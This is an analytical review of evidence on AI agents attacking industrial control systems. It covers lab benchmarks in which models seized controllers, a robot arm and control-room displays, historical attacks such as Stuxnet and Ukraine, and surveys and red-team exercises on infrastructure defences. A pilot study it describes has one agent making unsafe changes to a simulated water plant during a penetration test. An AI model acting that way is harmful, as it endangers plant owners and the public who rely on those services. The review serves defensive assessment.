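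The gap between the two groups of leading models is odd. Refusals might explain some of it, in which case the low scores would be weak evidence about ability. The setup may also have suited some models better than others. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the setup was relatively simple and that more capable supporting software could have helped the models. Such software made a large difference to Claude Sonnet 5 in Booz Allen's ranking.

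Frenos did not name the models, which makes the study much less useful. With the names, anyone could check whether the best planners also score highest on office ranges, and so whether office scores help predict industrial ones.

A plan that succeeds on paper may still fail at a real site, because its information may be out of date or a device may not behave as its manual describes. But an agent with a poor plan can improve it after seeing how the equipment responds, which a paper test doesn't allow. The success rate of real attacks could therefore be higher or lower than a 90% planning score.

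Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject. In a press release carried by CIO Influence, *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, the company describes its main product as an AI platform for simulated attacks on industrial networks. Planning attacks on a described network is close to what that product does, so a high score is good publicity. But Frenos also included the models that did badly, which it could have left out if it only wanted to frighten customers.

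Sabin writes that freely available models will eventually make these attacks easier. The best open-weight model scored 36.2%, well short of 90%, but AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind on other hacking tasks. If the same lag applies here, an open model could match the best planners by about spring 2027.

### Getting an unfamiliar controller to respond

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the IT steps that stopped the models on Cooling Tower. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to computer simulations of four industrial processes. They then gave an agent a harmful goal, a description of the process and direct network access to one controller. The agent could also see some readings from the process.

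The agent didn't know how the controller communicated or which of its stored values controlled what. It had to find out by trying, with general programming tools and public software for industrial protocols. Five models made 240 attempts in all, an average of three for each combination of model, controller and process. Zhou and colleagues recorded the network traffic and the state of the process separately, so an agent couldn't earn credit just by claiming success. The attempts ended as follows:

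| Furthest point the agent reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| No valid reading from the controller | 98 |
| A valid reading, but no change to a value that the process used | 5 |
| A change to such a value, but no lasting effect of the kind the task required | 62 |
| The required effect, sustained | 75 |

In 41% of attempts, the agent never got a valid reading. In 137 of the 142 attempts where it did, it also changed a value that mattered to the process. Making contact with the controller was therefore a large obstacle. Agents that managed it could nearly always interfere in some way, but causing a lasting effect was harder.

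The models achieved at least one complete success on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process. The attempts were short, averaging about half an hour. This is good evidence that general-purpose models can learn an unfamiliar industrial interface as they go, much as they learn the layout of an office network.

Some features made the test easier. The simulated processes were simpler than real ones, and the agent faced a single controller, whereas a plant may have hundreds. Agents were also told to change one value or a small group at a time and check the response, which is sensible advice that an amateur might not think to give. But safety rules barred some kinds of action that a real attacker could try.

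Researchers at Forescout, a network security company, used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one controller to another model from the same manufacturer. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that this left the second controller unusable. Water utilities, among others, use such controllers, according to Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*.

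Hundreds of dollars is cheap compared with hiring a specialist but expensive compared with attacking an office network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the whole of Zero Energy cost $168, although the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. If every type of controller needs its own adapted attack, a plant with a dozen types is expensive to attack, and an attack that works at one site may be useless at the next.

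That protection has limits. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' test didn't need to adapt an attack, because they could use the controllers' ordinary functions over the network. The variety of industrial equipment probably slowed them down, since 98 attempts produced no valid reading, but they learned to use a controller in far less time than Claude needed to adapt the attack.

The ruined controller points to another difference from office networks. On an unmonitored office range, a failed attack usually wastes only tokens. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack might disrupt essential services. Breaking the controller midway defeats an attacker who wants precise control of a process, but it may not matter to one who only wants to stop the process, so clumsiness is less of an obstacle to that attacker than it might seem.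 An agent can also do the plant's owner real harm without ever achieving its goal.

### How much industrial knowledge models already have

A common explanation for why industrial attacks are rare is that few attackers know how to carry them out. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a model can supply this knowledge by recognising an industrial gateway on a network map and explaining why it matters. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), security experts similarly say that attacking industrial systems takes expertise and effort that often discourage hackers, and that AI reduces both. They also say that AI gives defenders new ways to protect systems for which there have been few good security tools.

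Many of these experts work for companies that sell security, but independent evidence supports part of what they say. Industrial knowledge includes general facts, such as how a type of controller exchanges data, and facts about a particular site, such as which valve a stored value moves. The general facts are in manuals and standards that may well be in a model's training data, but the site facts often aren't written down outside the plant. Zhou and colleagues hid the site facts from their agents, which still found values that mattered in 137 of 240 attempts. However, the test systems were small and provided some feedback from the process, and the same search would take much longer among the thousands of values in a large plant.

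Models had some general knowledge of industrial control systems by 2025. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* describes how the company's AI agent reached the top ten in an industrial hacking contest. But the company was reporting on its own product, and the contest consisted of separate puzzles, so it has the same weaknesses as the capture-the-flag tests that AISI moved away from.

### An attack on a simulated water plant

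In summer 2025, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, used Claude to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Security teams recreate known attacks to look for gaps in their defences, then repeat the attack after each fix to see whether the fix worked. PNNL wanted to make that process faster.

PNNL's researchers built software that turned written instructions into sequences of actions, with ready-made tools for some of those actions. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

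This is evidence that a model can speed up experts, but not that it could attack a water plant alone, because the experts chose the attack, built the tools and knew the plant. Anthropic gives no success rate, and the "several weeks" is only an estimate of how long people would have taken. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its models are useful to defenders.

The project's most striking incident involved ordinary IT. When one of the ready-made tools failed against a Windows security feature, Claude found another known way to do the same job. Such persistence is useful in a plant too, but the incident doesn't show that the model understood water treatment.

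Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in the project, was more than a year old by autumn 2026. Newer models would probably need less help, but this project alone is not enough to estimate how much less.

### From the outer boundary to a robot arm

Booz Allen's tests came closest to a complete industrial attack. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stands in for a manufacturing plant. It has hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, arranged in layers as they would be in a working factory.

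The operators told the models only where the plant's subnetworks began and ended, and gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. The models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

Several details suggest that the models understood industrial systems. One model worked out from network traffic that a device protected electrical equipment, and marked it as critical to safety. Another changed the operators' display software, saw that the control room screens stayed the same, and worked out its mistake. A controller also rejected a stop command at first. The models often changed their approach after such setbacks, which they could not have done by following a plan written in advance.

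In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. Pogorelec argues that this leaves human defenders almost no time to intervene. That is true of many organisations, but the security team at the water organisation in CISA's exercise isolated two of its three machines within 10 minutes, which would have been quick enough if the alert had come at the start. The 16-minute run may also be the fastest one, and a typical time would be more useful to a defender.

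The boundary in Booz Allen's laboratory was probably much weaker than Zero Energy, the hardened network that AISI built. A model crossed the laboratory's boundary in a quarter of an hour, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took about 20 times as long, even with an unintended head start. The goals and networks differ too much for a precise comparison. If the laboratory's boundary was weak, though, owners can learn more from Booz Allen's result about what happens after an intruder gets through a weak boundary than about whether a strong one would hold.

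Booz Allen's laboratory had firewalls, separation between parts of the network and security software on individual machines, which slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the published accounts don't mention a security team doing so. Paul Shaver, who runs industrial security at the company Armadin, told Sabin that AI agents can already explore networks without necessarily setting off alerts, although the models evidently set off some in this laboratory.

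The eight-out-of-eight result shows that the models can meet the objectives, but not that they can do so reliably. On one run, a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. Even if the models had made exactly one attempt at each objective, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of 63%. Booz Allen also chose both the objectives and the laboratory.

The rules required a model to pause for a person's approval before any physical action. This was a reasonable precaution, and a real attacker could approve every action. But it means the robot arm case doesn't quite show a model attacking without human involvement, and a careful supervisor could also have stopped a model from making a damaging mistake.

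Pogorelec writes that the AI mostly did things a skilled engineer could have done, and that it mainly sped up work that used to take several specialists days. Booz Allen would have stronger evidence for this if it had given human testers the same objectives and starting information. The Stanford-led team did that on a university network, so its comparison is more convincing.

Booz Allen also has much to gain from the findings, since its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 industrial security assessments. The robot arm presumably did move, and nobody has disputed that. The firm's interest matters more for choices such as how strong to make the boundary and which run to publicise.

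### How closely the laboratories resembled a working site

The tests differ greatly in how much of an industrial site they included:

| Test | Industrial equipment | What the AI started with |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Simulated | Access to the IT part of the network |
| Frenos planning study | None | Information about potential targets |
| Zhou and colleagues | Four real controllers, with simulated processes | Direct access to one controller |
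| Forescout controller study | Real controller | An existing attack on a similar controller |
| PNNL water plant | Detailed simulation of a treatment plant | Instructions and tools from experts |
| Booz Allen laboratory | Real controllers, sensors, motor drive and robotic arm | The positions of the subnetworks |

Booz Allen's laboratory is the closest to a working site. It uses real controllers and, unlike The Last Ones, is large enough for an agent to get lost in. But it is still a miniature factory, which differs from a waterworks or power grid. A grid's controllers are far apart, and the connections between them may be slow or unreliable. A tank or boiler may take many minutes to respond to a command, while a robotic arm moves immediately, and the delay makes it harder for an agent to learn from its mistakes.

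The tests' largest omission is people. Operators in a real control room know what their screens normally look like, and many would call someone if the displays suddenly changed. In Booz Allen's tests, a model took over the control room's full display, which would have alerted everyone on shift at a working plant.

A laboratory may also be harder to attack than a real plant. Specialists built Booz Allen's network and understand it well, while a working plant may rely on old, unpatched equipment. It may also have a forgotten connection between the office network and the controllers that a laboratory's designers would not think to include. Without knowing how many sites have such a connection, we cannot tell whether these tests make industrial attacks look too easy or too hard on average.

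The boundary between the office network and the controllers matters most. If a site really allows no traffic from the office to the controllers, or has a gateway that physically lets data out of the control network but not in, a model's skill with controllers is of little use until it finds another way across. Zhou and colleagues' agents started on the controllers' side of any such boundary, and Booz Allen's agents crossed theirs quickly, so neither test measured how a strong model would do against a strong industrial boundary. A version of Zero Energy with a control network behind it would measure this.

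### Whether office scores predict industrial ones

Among these tests, only AISI's give scores for named models on both an office range and an industrial one:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The model that did best on the office range was also the only one to finish the industrial range, as we would expect if office scores give useful warning of industrial skill. But there are only three results, and two come from versions of the same model. The newer version completed Cooling Tower three fewer times than the office range, but this isn't good evidence that industrial targets are harder for it, because with ten attempts on each range the gap could easily be chance.

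The design of Cooling Tower also makes the two scores likely to agree. A model has to get through an IT part before it can show any industrial skill, so one that is weak on office networks will fail however much it knows about power plants. Real attacks usually begin the same way, so office scores are relevant to plant owners, but agreement between the scores doesn't show that the two kinds of skill improve together.

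To find out, researchers would need to take models whose results on office networks differ widely and test them on industrial equipment they can reach directly. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are one such pair, since Sol never solved Zero Energy and Astra solved it every time. If the two did about equally well on Zhou and colleagues' controllers, their office results would be little help in predicting industrial skill. If Astra led by a similar margin there, office ranges would be a much better warning for the people who run power stations and waterworks.

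## Does control of an industrial network lead to physical damage?

An intruder who controls an industrial network can often stop the process, but damaging the plant is much harder. Townsend reported that AI agents moved equipment in a laboratory, though moving a machine doesn't necessarily put it at risk of breaking.

Harm can be divided into three grades. A nuisance takes up staff time but doesn't interrupt the service, for example when operators lose a display and have to read the gauges themselves. An outage cuts off power, water or fuel until somebody restores it. Lasting damage means broken equipment or injured people. The grades can overlap, since an hour-long power cut is an irritation for most households, but a week-long one in winter will probably kill some people.

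### Two stages

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) is the best-known account of how industrial attacks develop. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. The paper was written for the SANS Institute, an American company that trains security staff. Robert M. Lee, one of its two authors, now runs Dragos.

In the first stage, which looks much like ordinary spying, the attacker gets into the organisation's network, secures a way back in and gathers information about the plant. In the second stage, the attacker works out how to produce a particular effect on that plant's process, tests the method and then uses it. The Last Ones and Zero Energy cover only first-stage skills. Cooling Tower and the controller tests by Zhou and colleagues cover part of the second stage, on simplified processes.

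The second stage was traditionally slow because engineers design each plant around its own process. To cause a predictable effect, an attacker must understand that process, the reasons behind the control system's design and the safety system that may intervene. According to Assante and Lee, the attacker must then test the method on similar or identical equipment, and may have to buy some. They suggest governments could watch for unusual purchases of such equipment. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019) estimates that this learning and development may take months or years after the attacker first gets in.

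Disrupting a control system is considerably easier than making the industrial process do something specific, and keeping the ability to do it again is harder still.

Many intruders never try to cause physical damage. Havex, a spying campaign against industrial companies, collected information from thousands of sites over at least three years, but by 2015 nobody had documented a second stage. The attackers may still have been capable of one. Assante and Lee point out that spying is often worth more to an attacker than sabotage, and access gained now can be useful later.

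Time is also a cost in itself. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) describes an economic model in which a two-phase attack quickly becomes less attractive as time passes, and as the first phase alone becomes more profitable. A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose an intruder could make *v* immediately, perhaps from a ransom, or *V* from a physical attack after *m* months of preparation. If the owner has a chance *c* of discovering the intruder in any given month, waiting pays only if

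*V* × (1 − *c*)^*m* > *v*

If attackers have a 5% chance of being discovered each month, a year of preparation makes sense only if the physical attack is worth nearly twice as much to them as the ransom. For three years of preparation, it has to be worth more than six times as much, even before paying for engineers and test equipment. This calculation applies better to criminals than to armies, because governments have other motives.

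### Five attacks

Five well-known attacks give some idea of how well the model works:

| Attack | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Perhaps three or four years | Destroyed centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | About six months | 225,000 customers lost power | Several hours, with restricted operations for longer |
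| Ukrainian power grid, 2016 | Probably months | Part of Kyiv lost power | About an hour |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | At least months | Two emergency shutdowns | The plant restarted with no reported damage |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | About a week | The company shut its fuel pipeline | Restart after five days |

The Stuxnet malware made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant destroy themselves. Assante and Lee write that the campaign may have started in 2006 or 2007, and that the attackers probably came to know the control system at least as well as the engineers on site. Outside estimates put the loss at around 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet is the only one of the five attacks known to have caused significant lasting damage to process equipment, but it delayed Iran's enrichment programme without ending it. It fits the two-stage model very well, but Assante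 and Lee used it as a case study, so it isn't an independent test of the model.

The first Ukrainian attack, on 23 December 2015, is a fairer test because it came about two months after the model was published. According to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the attackers hit three regional electricity companies within half an hour. (E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information.) The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) calls the resulting power outage the first publicly acknowledged one caused by a cyberattack.

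Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* puts the preparation time at about six months. That supports the model, although Assante and Lee also helped write the SANS analysis and so were partly judging their own idea. Power returned after several hours, but the companies took much longer to recover fully. Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016) quotes a US government alert, issued about two months after the attack, that described all three companies as still working "under constrained operations".

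Lee attributes the 2015 and 2016 attacks to the same group. The 2016 attack used malware written for electricity grids and cut about a fifth of Kyiv's power, but only for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also meant to damage equipment but failed. If he was right, the group still couldn't get the second stage to work properly, even with another year of experience and purpose-built malware.

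At a plant in Saudi Arabia, intruders used malware known as Triton to reach the safety system. American prosecutors later accused an employee of a Russian government research institute of involvement, and said the malware had triggered two automatic emergency shutdowns. After the first, the plant restarted without anybody discovering the intruders. *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) lists Triton among attacks that disrupted a physical process "in order to achieve their goal". This is doubtful, because the second shutdown led to the attackers' discovery. They more likely triggered the shutdowns by mistake while preparing for something worse.

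The Colonial Pipeline attack doesn't fit the model. In May 2021, criminals encrypted some of the company's office computers about a week after they first got in. They are not known to have touched the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers across the American southeast queued for petrol. Of the attacks discussed here, this one took the least preparation and caused by far the longest interruption to the public's supply.

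The two-stage model is therefore a better guide to deliberate damage than to outages, which may need only the first stage. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) cites a SANS survey of 696 industrial security professionals. In 31% of ransomware incidents affecting industrial systems, the facility or system was down for eight to 30 days, and in another 11% for one to three months. Ransomware criminals don't normally study the physics of the equipment, so scores on office ranges may be reasonably relevant to the risk of an outage, even though they are weak evidence about lasting damage.

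Five famous attacks are a small and unrepresentative sample, and other attacks may never have been recognized. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says that 30% of the incidents Dragos investigated in 2025 began because someone suspected something was wrong, but that in most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Owners may have blamed faulty equipment for some successful attacks, as happened at first at the Saudi plant.

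### What limits the damage

At a plant with an independent safety system, an attacker who has taken over the ordinary controllers still has to defeat the safety system. Assante and Lee warn that putting both on the same network greatly reduces the attacker's work and gives defenders fewer chances to notice the attack.

A safety system usually prevents damage by shutting the plant down. That is a good trade at a refinery, where a shutdown is mostly a financial problem, but a worse one at a plant that supplies a city. The attacker may also have wanted the shutdown.

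Some protective devices use no software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, and a fuse melts when too much current flows through it. Commands sent over the network can't prevent either. But engineers choose such devices for the faults they expect, and each device responds only to the danger it was built for. A relief valve can't detect that a batch of medicine has the wrong ingredients. Assante and Lee list spoiled products and slowly worsening quality among the less obvious kinds of industrial harm, alongside the more familiar fears about power grids and dams.

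People can sometimes run the process by hand. Staff in Ukraine did this in 2015, which is a major reason power returned within hours. Other sites may not manage as well. In the SANS survey, only 15% of respondents said their critical operations could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know, which leaves about 11% who presumably couldn't.

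Their bosses are more confident. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that every security leader in a separate SANS survey expected production to continue if attackers took over the whole office network. Of these, 38% expected their isolated industrial systems to run indefinitely, and 62% expected to get by for a while on manual controls. The two surveys asked different questions, and SANS doesn't give the number of leaders who responded. Colonial Pipeline is a good reason to doubt their unanimous answer. Only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical testing, and 58% said they require plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to operate the manual controls, to attend emergency exercises.

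Recovery estimates are similarly uncertain. Of all respondents, 27% thought they could restore their most critical facility within a day if they had to run it by hand or rebuild its control systems. The share was 46% among organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and included industrial systems in their recovery planning. Testing may have made those organisations faster, or well-run organisations may be more likely to test. According to Hinton, another company's research found that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

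Differences between sites also limit how far an attack can spread. Criminals can use the same ransomware against thousands of offices because most offices run similar software. Industrial plants differ in their machinery, controllers and safety limits. The Ukrainian attackers hit three companies at once, but switching off electricity requires much less knowledge of each site than breaking a particular machine. Standardised equipment, such as identical solar inverters on many sites, would weaken this protection.

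Of the organisations surveyed, 34% had an incident in the past year. Of the reported incidents, 72% involved downtime and 13% affected safety, though not necessarily by hurting anyone. The safety share was nearly double the previous one. If each affected organisation had one typical incident, about a quarter of all respondents had downtime and about 4% had an effect on safety. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and organisations that have had an incident may be more likely to answer it, so the ratio of downtime to safety effects is probably more reliable than either figure.

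### Can AI supply the missing knowledge?

If the second stage is slow because attackers don't understand the plant, a model that explains the plant to them could make it much faster. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, a security services company, told Alspach that it is now worth an attacker's time to study equipment they will never see again, because the work takes "three minutes with an LLM" and about $3. The only closely comparable published case, Forescout's work on adapting an attack from one controller to another, took hours and hundreds of dollars. His general point still holds, because hundreds of dollars is very little.

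Another advantage of AI is that it "doesn't have the problem with patience", as Harry Thomas, the Frenos co-founder, told Sabin. This matters when the job is to read thousands of pages of manuals and alarm records. Assante and Lee noted in 2015 that office networks often hold a lot of information about the plant. An agent that takes over an office network may therefore find much of what it needs there, and can read it far faster than a human team.

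Faster preparation might also lead some criminals who now take the ransom to wait and carry out a physical attack instead. If AI cuts preparation from a year to two months, and the owner's chance of discovering the intruder stays at 5% per month, a physical attack has to be worth only 11% more than the ransom to justify the wait, instead of 85% more.

The main reply is that much of what an attacker needs to know about a particular site isn't written down. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk, and only 5% reported no such dependence. This is indirect evidence, since those people may matter for their judgement or authority as well as their knowledge. But it suggests that an intruder who copied every file at a typical plant would still lack some of the knowledge they needed.

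Attackers would also have trouble testing an attack beforehand. Some large plants have detailed simulators for training operators, but a small waterworks is unlikely to have one for an intruder to steal. An AI model could build a simulation from the plant's documents, but it couldn't check the simulation's accuracy without comparing it with the real process. Wieczorek told Alspach that such systems are hard to defend because there may be only 12 of a given system in the world. That scarcity also makes it hard for an attacker to get one to practise on.

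An agent could skip the simulator and experiment on the live plant. Assante and Lee thought only brazen attackers with a very low opinion of the plant's staff would do this. Zhou and colleagues' agents learned to use unfamiliar controllers this way, often in about half an hour, but nobody was watching them. At a working plant, each experiment might alert an operator or trip the safety system. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* argues that odd behaviour in the physical process during this learning period is the most likely sign to reveal an attacker before any damage. Live experiments are therefore a poor way to prepare for lasting damage, but they may be enough for an attacker who only wants an outage.

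Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a real intrusion in which the attacker's AI model identified a Mexican water utility's link to its industrial systems without prior instruction, then failed to get through it. Dragos concludes that current models make industrial systems more visible to intruders but provide no new abilities specific to those systems. That conclusion may already be out of date, because the intrusion took place in early 2026, well before the models that performed well in the autumn's laboratory tests. The attempt also ended before the second stage, so it doesn't show how much a model would have helped there.

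AI probably shortens the learning part of the second stage a good deal and the testing part much less. Researchers could check this by giving models the real documents for a plant that has a good simulator and asking them to predict how the process would respond to various changes. They could then compare those predictions with the simulator's results and with the predictions of engineers from other plants. If the models did as well as the engineers, the scarcity of specialists would no longer be much protection.

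### Breaking things by accident

The points above apply to an attacker who wants a particular effect. An intruder can also disrupt industrial systems by mistake because they are so sensitive, and Assante and Lee warn that an operation meant only for spying may turn into an attack. This is a serious risk for a government that is spying, because the other side may think the disruption was deliberate.

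A small 2026 experiment at Stanford University looked at this risk with AI agents. Ho, in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, gave four fairly small models half an hour each to look for weaknesses in a simulated water treatment plant, and the same on a simulated business website. The agents received rules of engagement, as a professional tester would. Every 20 seconds, an automatic check recorded whether the service still worked and, for the water plant, whether chemical levels were safe. The water plant results were:

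| Model | Weaknesses found, out of 10 | Checks passed | Unsafe changes to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 8 | 17% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The most capable agent on the water plant was the only one that disrupted it, and the disruption lasted most of the session. The other three may have done no harm largely because they achieved so little.

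Ho concludes that models which found more weaknesses tended to interfere more with the service. The evidence is thin, because each model had one run on each system and a single model caused all the disruption at the water plant. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found the most weaknesses, 8 of 11, without interrupting the service, although it exposed a great many personal records. Ho describes the study as a pilot rather than a ranking.

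One disruptive run out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%, and even that range treats the four models as interchangeable, which they plainly aren't. The published results also don't separate checks that failed because chemical levels were unsafe from those that failed because a service had stopped responding. At a real waterworks, unsafe chemical levels could make people ill, while an unresponsive service might only inconvenience the operators.

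Ho's risk scores also include a penalty that the paper doesn't explain. Each run scores 1 / (1 + *L*), where *L* is the weighted total of harmful events. The three agents that made no unsafe changes would have scored 1 if only unsafe changes counted, but each scored 0.69, which means *L* was 0.45. Claude Haiku scored 0.61, or an *L* of about 0.65, so the one disruptive run looks only slightly worse than the rest. The share of checks passed is much more informative.

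The experiment is well worth repeating on a larger scale, with stronger models, many attempts and several kinds of plant. It could also compare agents told to be careful with agents given no such instruction. A stronger model might understand the process well enough to avoid accidents, or it might reach more of the equipment and cause more accidents. Until someone measures this, a plant owner who wants an AI agent to look for weaknesses should run it on a copy of the control system first.

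## How well defended is real infrastructure?

The weak-target reading holds only if many real operators are about as easy to attack as The Last Ones. The NCSC blames weaknesses that owners have tolerated for years, but only in general terms, and the published measurements are more mixed.

Some of the most direct measurements come from CISA's red team, professionals who attack an organisation's live network at its request. They typically spend about three months trying to get in, avoid detection and reach the systems the owner considers most sensitive.

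### How far CISA's red team got

CISA (2023) and CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* each describe an exercise at one infrastructure operator. An advisory from August 2026 covers two more organisations. Starks reported on it, as did WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre, in *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026).

| Organisation | How far the team got | What the defenders did |
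|---|---|---|
| Large operator with many sites, 2022 | Most of the office network, but neither of two sensitive systems | Noticed nothing |
| Infrastructure operator, published November 2024 | Some sensitive systems and an operator's monitoring screen, but not the industrial network | Removed much of the team's access, after a warning from CISA |
| Government organisation, published August 2026 | Sensitive business systems and cloud accounts | Never responded |
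| Water utility, published August 2026 | Sensitive business systems, cloud accounts and the edge of the boundary zone | Isolated the team at the start and again at the boundary |

The 2022 operator had what CISA called a "mature cyber posture", yet its staff did not detect the team at any point in the exercise, even when the team was trying to set off a response. A request for a second login factor kept the team out of one of the two sensitive systems, and the exercise ended before the team could reach the other. With another month, the team might well have reached both.

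The operator in the November 2024 advisory did better in some ways. A security control that the team hadn't known about blocked its first attempt to get in. The team then found an opening left by someone else's security test, and about two weeks later it controlled the Windows accounts. The defenders started hunting for intruders only after CISA formally reported the opening. Over several weeks they cut the team back to four machines, but the organisers then told the defenders to stand down so the exercise could continue. Some of the team's later progress may have depended on that decision.

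This operator's security staff had reported the outdated software that let the team in, and managers had accepted the risk. Near the end, the team took several deliberately noticeable actions. Staff didn't report any reaction to some of them, and an alert that should have caught another was switched off. When the team simulated ransomware on nine people's computers, two of the nine reported it.

The water utility isolated the first three machines within 20 minutes, so CISA asked it for a foothold and continued from there. The team then took full control of the office network and gained access to every employee's cloud email. Defenders caught the team again when it reached a gateway machine in front of the industrial network. WaterISAC attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting staff act quickly, and says the utility did not have a bigger budget.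 WaterISAC has an interest in encouraging its members, but the response times support its explanation.

In all four exercises, the team gained control of the main user accounts, though at the water utility it needed help to start. Even if these four were a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as 40%. The sample isn't random, because organisations volunteer for these exercises and CISA publishes few of them. But CISA writes that its teams usually gain this control, and that defenders who can quickly secure and monitor their account systems are rare. In an exercise at a federal agency, which is not an infrastructure operator, the team went unnoticed throughout the first phase (CISA, 2024).

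The office networks therefore had a lot in common with an easy range. They had old flaws and a route for attackers to follow, though nobody had planted it, and defenders often didn't respond. They were still harder to attack than The Last Ones, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CISA's professionals needed weeks, partly because they had to break in first and were trying to avoid detection.

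Industrial networks fared better, as neither of the two teams that tried to reach one succeeded. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, since two failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 84%.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys cover far more organisations than CISA can test by attacking them. In SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025), more than 330 industrial security professionals reported detecting nearly half of their incidents within 24 hours. The true share must be lower, because respondents could not report incidents they never noticed.

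Other answers to the same survey suggest that many incidents went unnoticed. According to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, only 12.6% of respondents could see every stage of an attack on their industrial systems. Half of the incidents began with unauthorised access from outside, often through a supplier's maintenance connection. An infographic from Dragos (2025) reports that 49% of respondents had detection designed for OT, with much less coverage close to the equipment.

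SANS sells security training and Dragos, which sponsored the survey, sells industrial monitoring, so both benefit if owners worry about detection. But the choice of respondents probably makes sites look better defended than they are, because a small waterworks with no security staff has nobody to fill in a survey for security professionals. The figures are also a year old, and SANS scheduled a presentation of its next survey for November 2026 (Christopher, 2026, *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*).

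Dragos also publishes what its own staff find when customers hire them. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* gives these figures for 2025:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor separation between office and industrial networks | 81% of service reports |
| Systems reachable from the internet | 53% of service reports |
| Significant problems with remote access | 49% of service reports |
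| Substantial gaps in OT monitoring | 46% of architecture reviews |

Dragos reports inconsistent figures for monitoring. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reverses the last figure, stating that only 46% of assessments found *adequate* monitoring. Slides from Dragos (2026) label the 46% as gaps, so that is more likely to be right. For industrial networks in general, Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) estimates that fewer than 10% have meaningful monitoring, while Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) puts the share with visibility at 30%. The company may be using different definitions. Either figure would imply that most industrial networks lack monitoring, but none of these numbers is reliable enough to quote as a measurement.

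A site resembles an easy range only if several weaknesses occur together. Take internet exposure, poor separation and monitoring gaps, at 53%, 81% and 46%. If they were independent, the share of sites with all three would be

0.53 × 0.81 × 0.46 ≈ 20%

The share could be anywhere from zero, if the problems mostly fell on different sites, to 46%, if the same badly run sites had all of them. Dragos could easily settle this by publishing how often the problems occur together. Even then, the share would describe only Dragos's customers, who are not typical. They can afford a specialist firm, which suggests better defences than average, but some of them called because something had gone wrong.

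### Why unpatched doesn't always mean exposed

Patching figures are perhaps the least useful guide to how easy a plant is to attack, though they look alarming. Dragos found that a quarter of the security advisories it assessed in 2025 offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk, so even a diligent owner would have been left with known flaws. But it judged that only about 3% of the flaws needed immediate action. Another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection, and 27% probably never needed fixing. Attackers were using 4% of the flaws.

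According to the Dragos slides, 73% of the flaws are deep inside industrial networks and 22% are at or near the border with the office network. A flaw deep inside matters much less if the border keeps attackers out. Many owners can't rely on that, because Dragos found poor network separation in 81% of its service reports.

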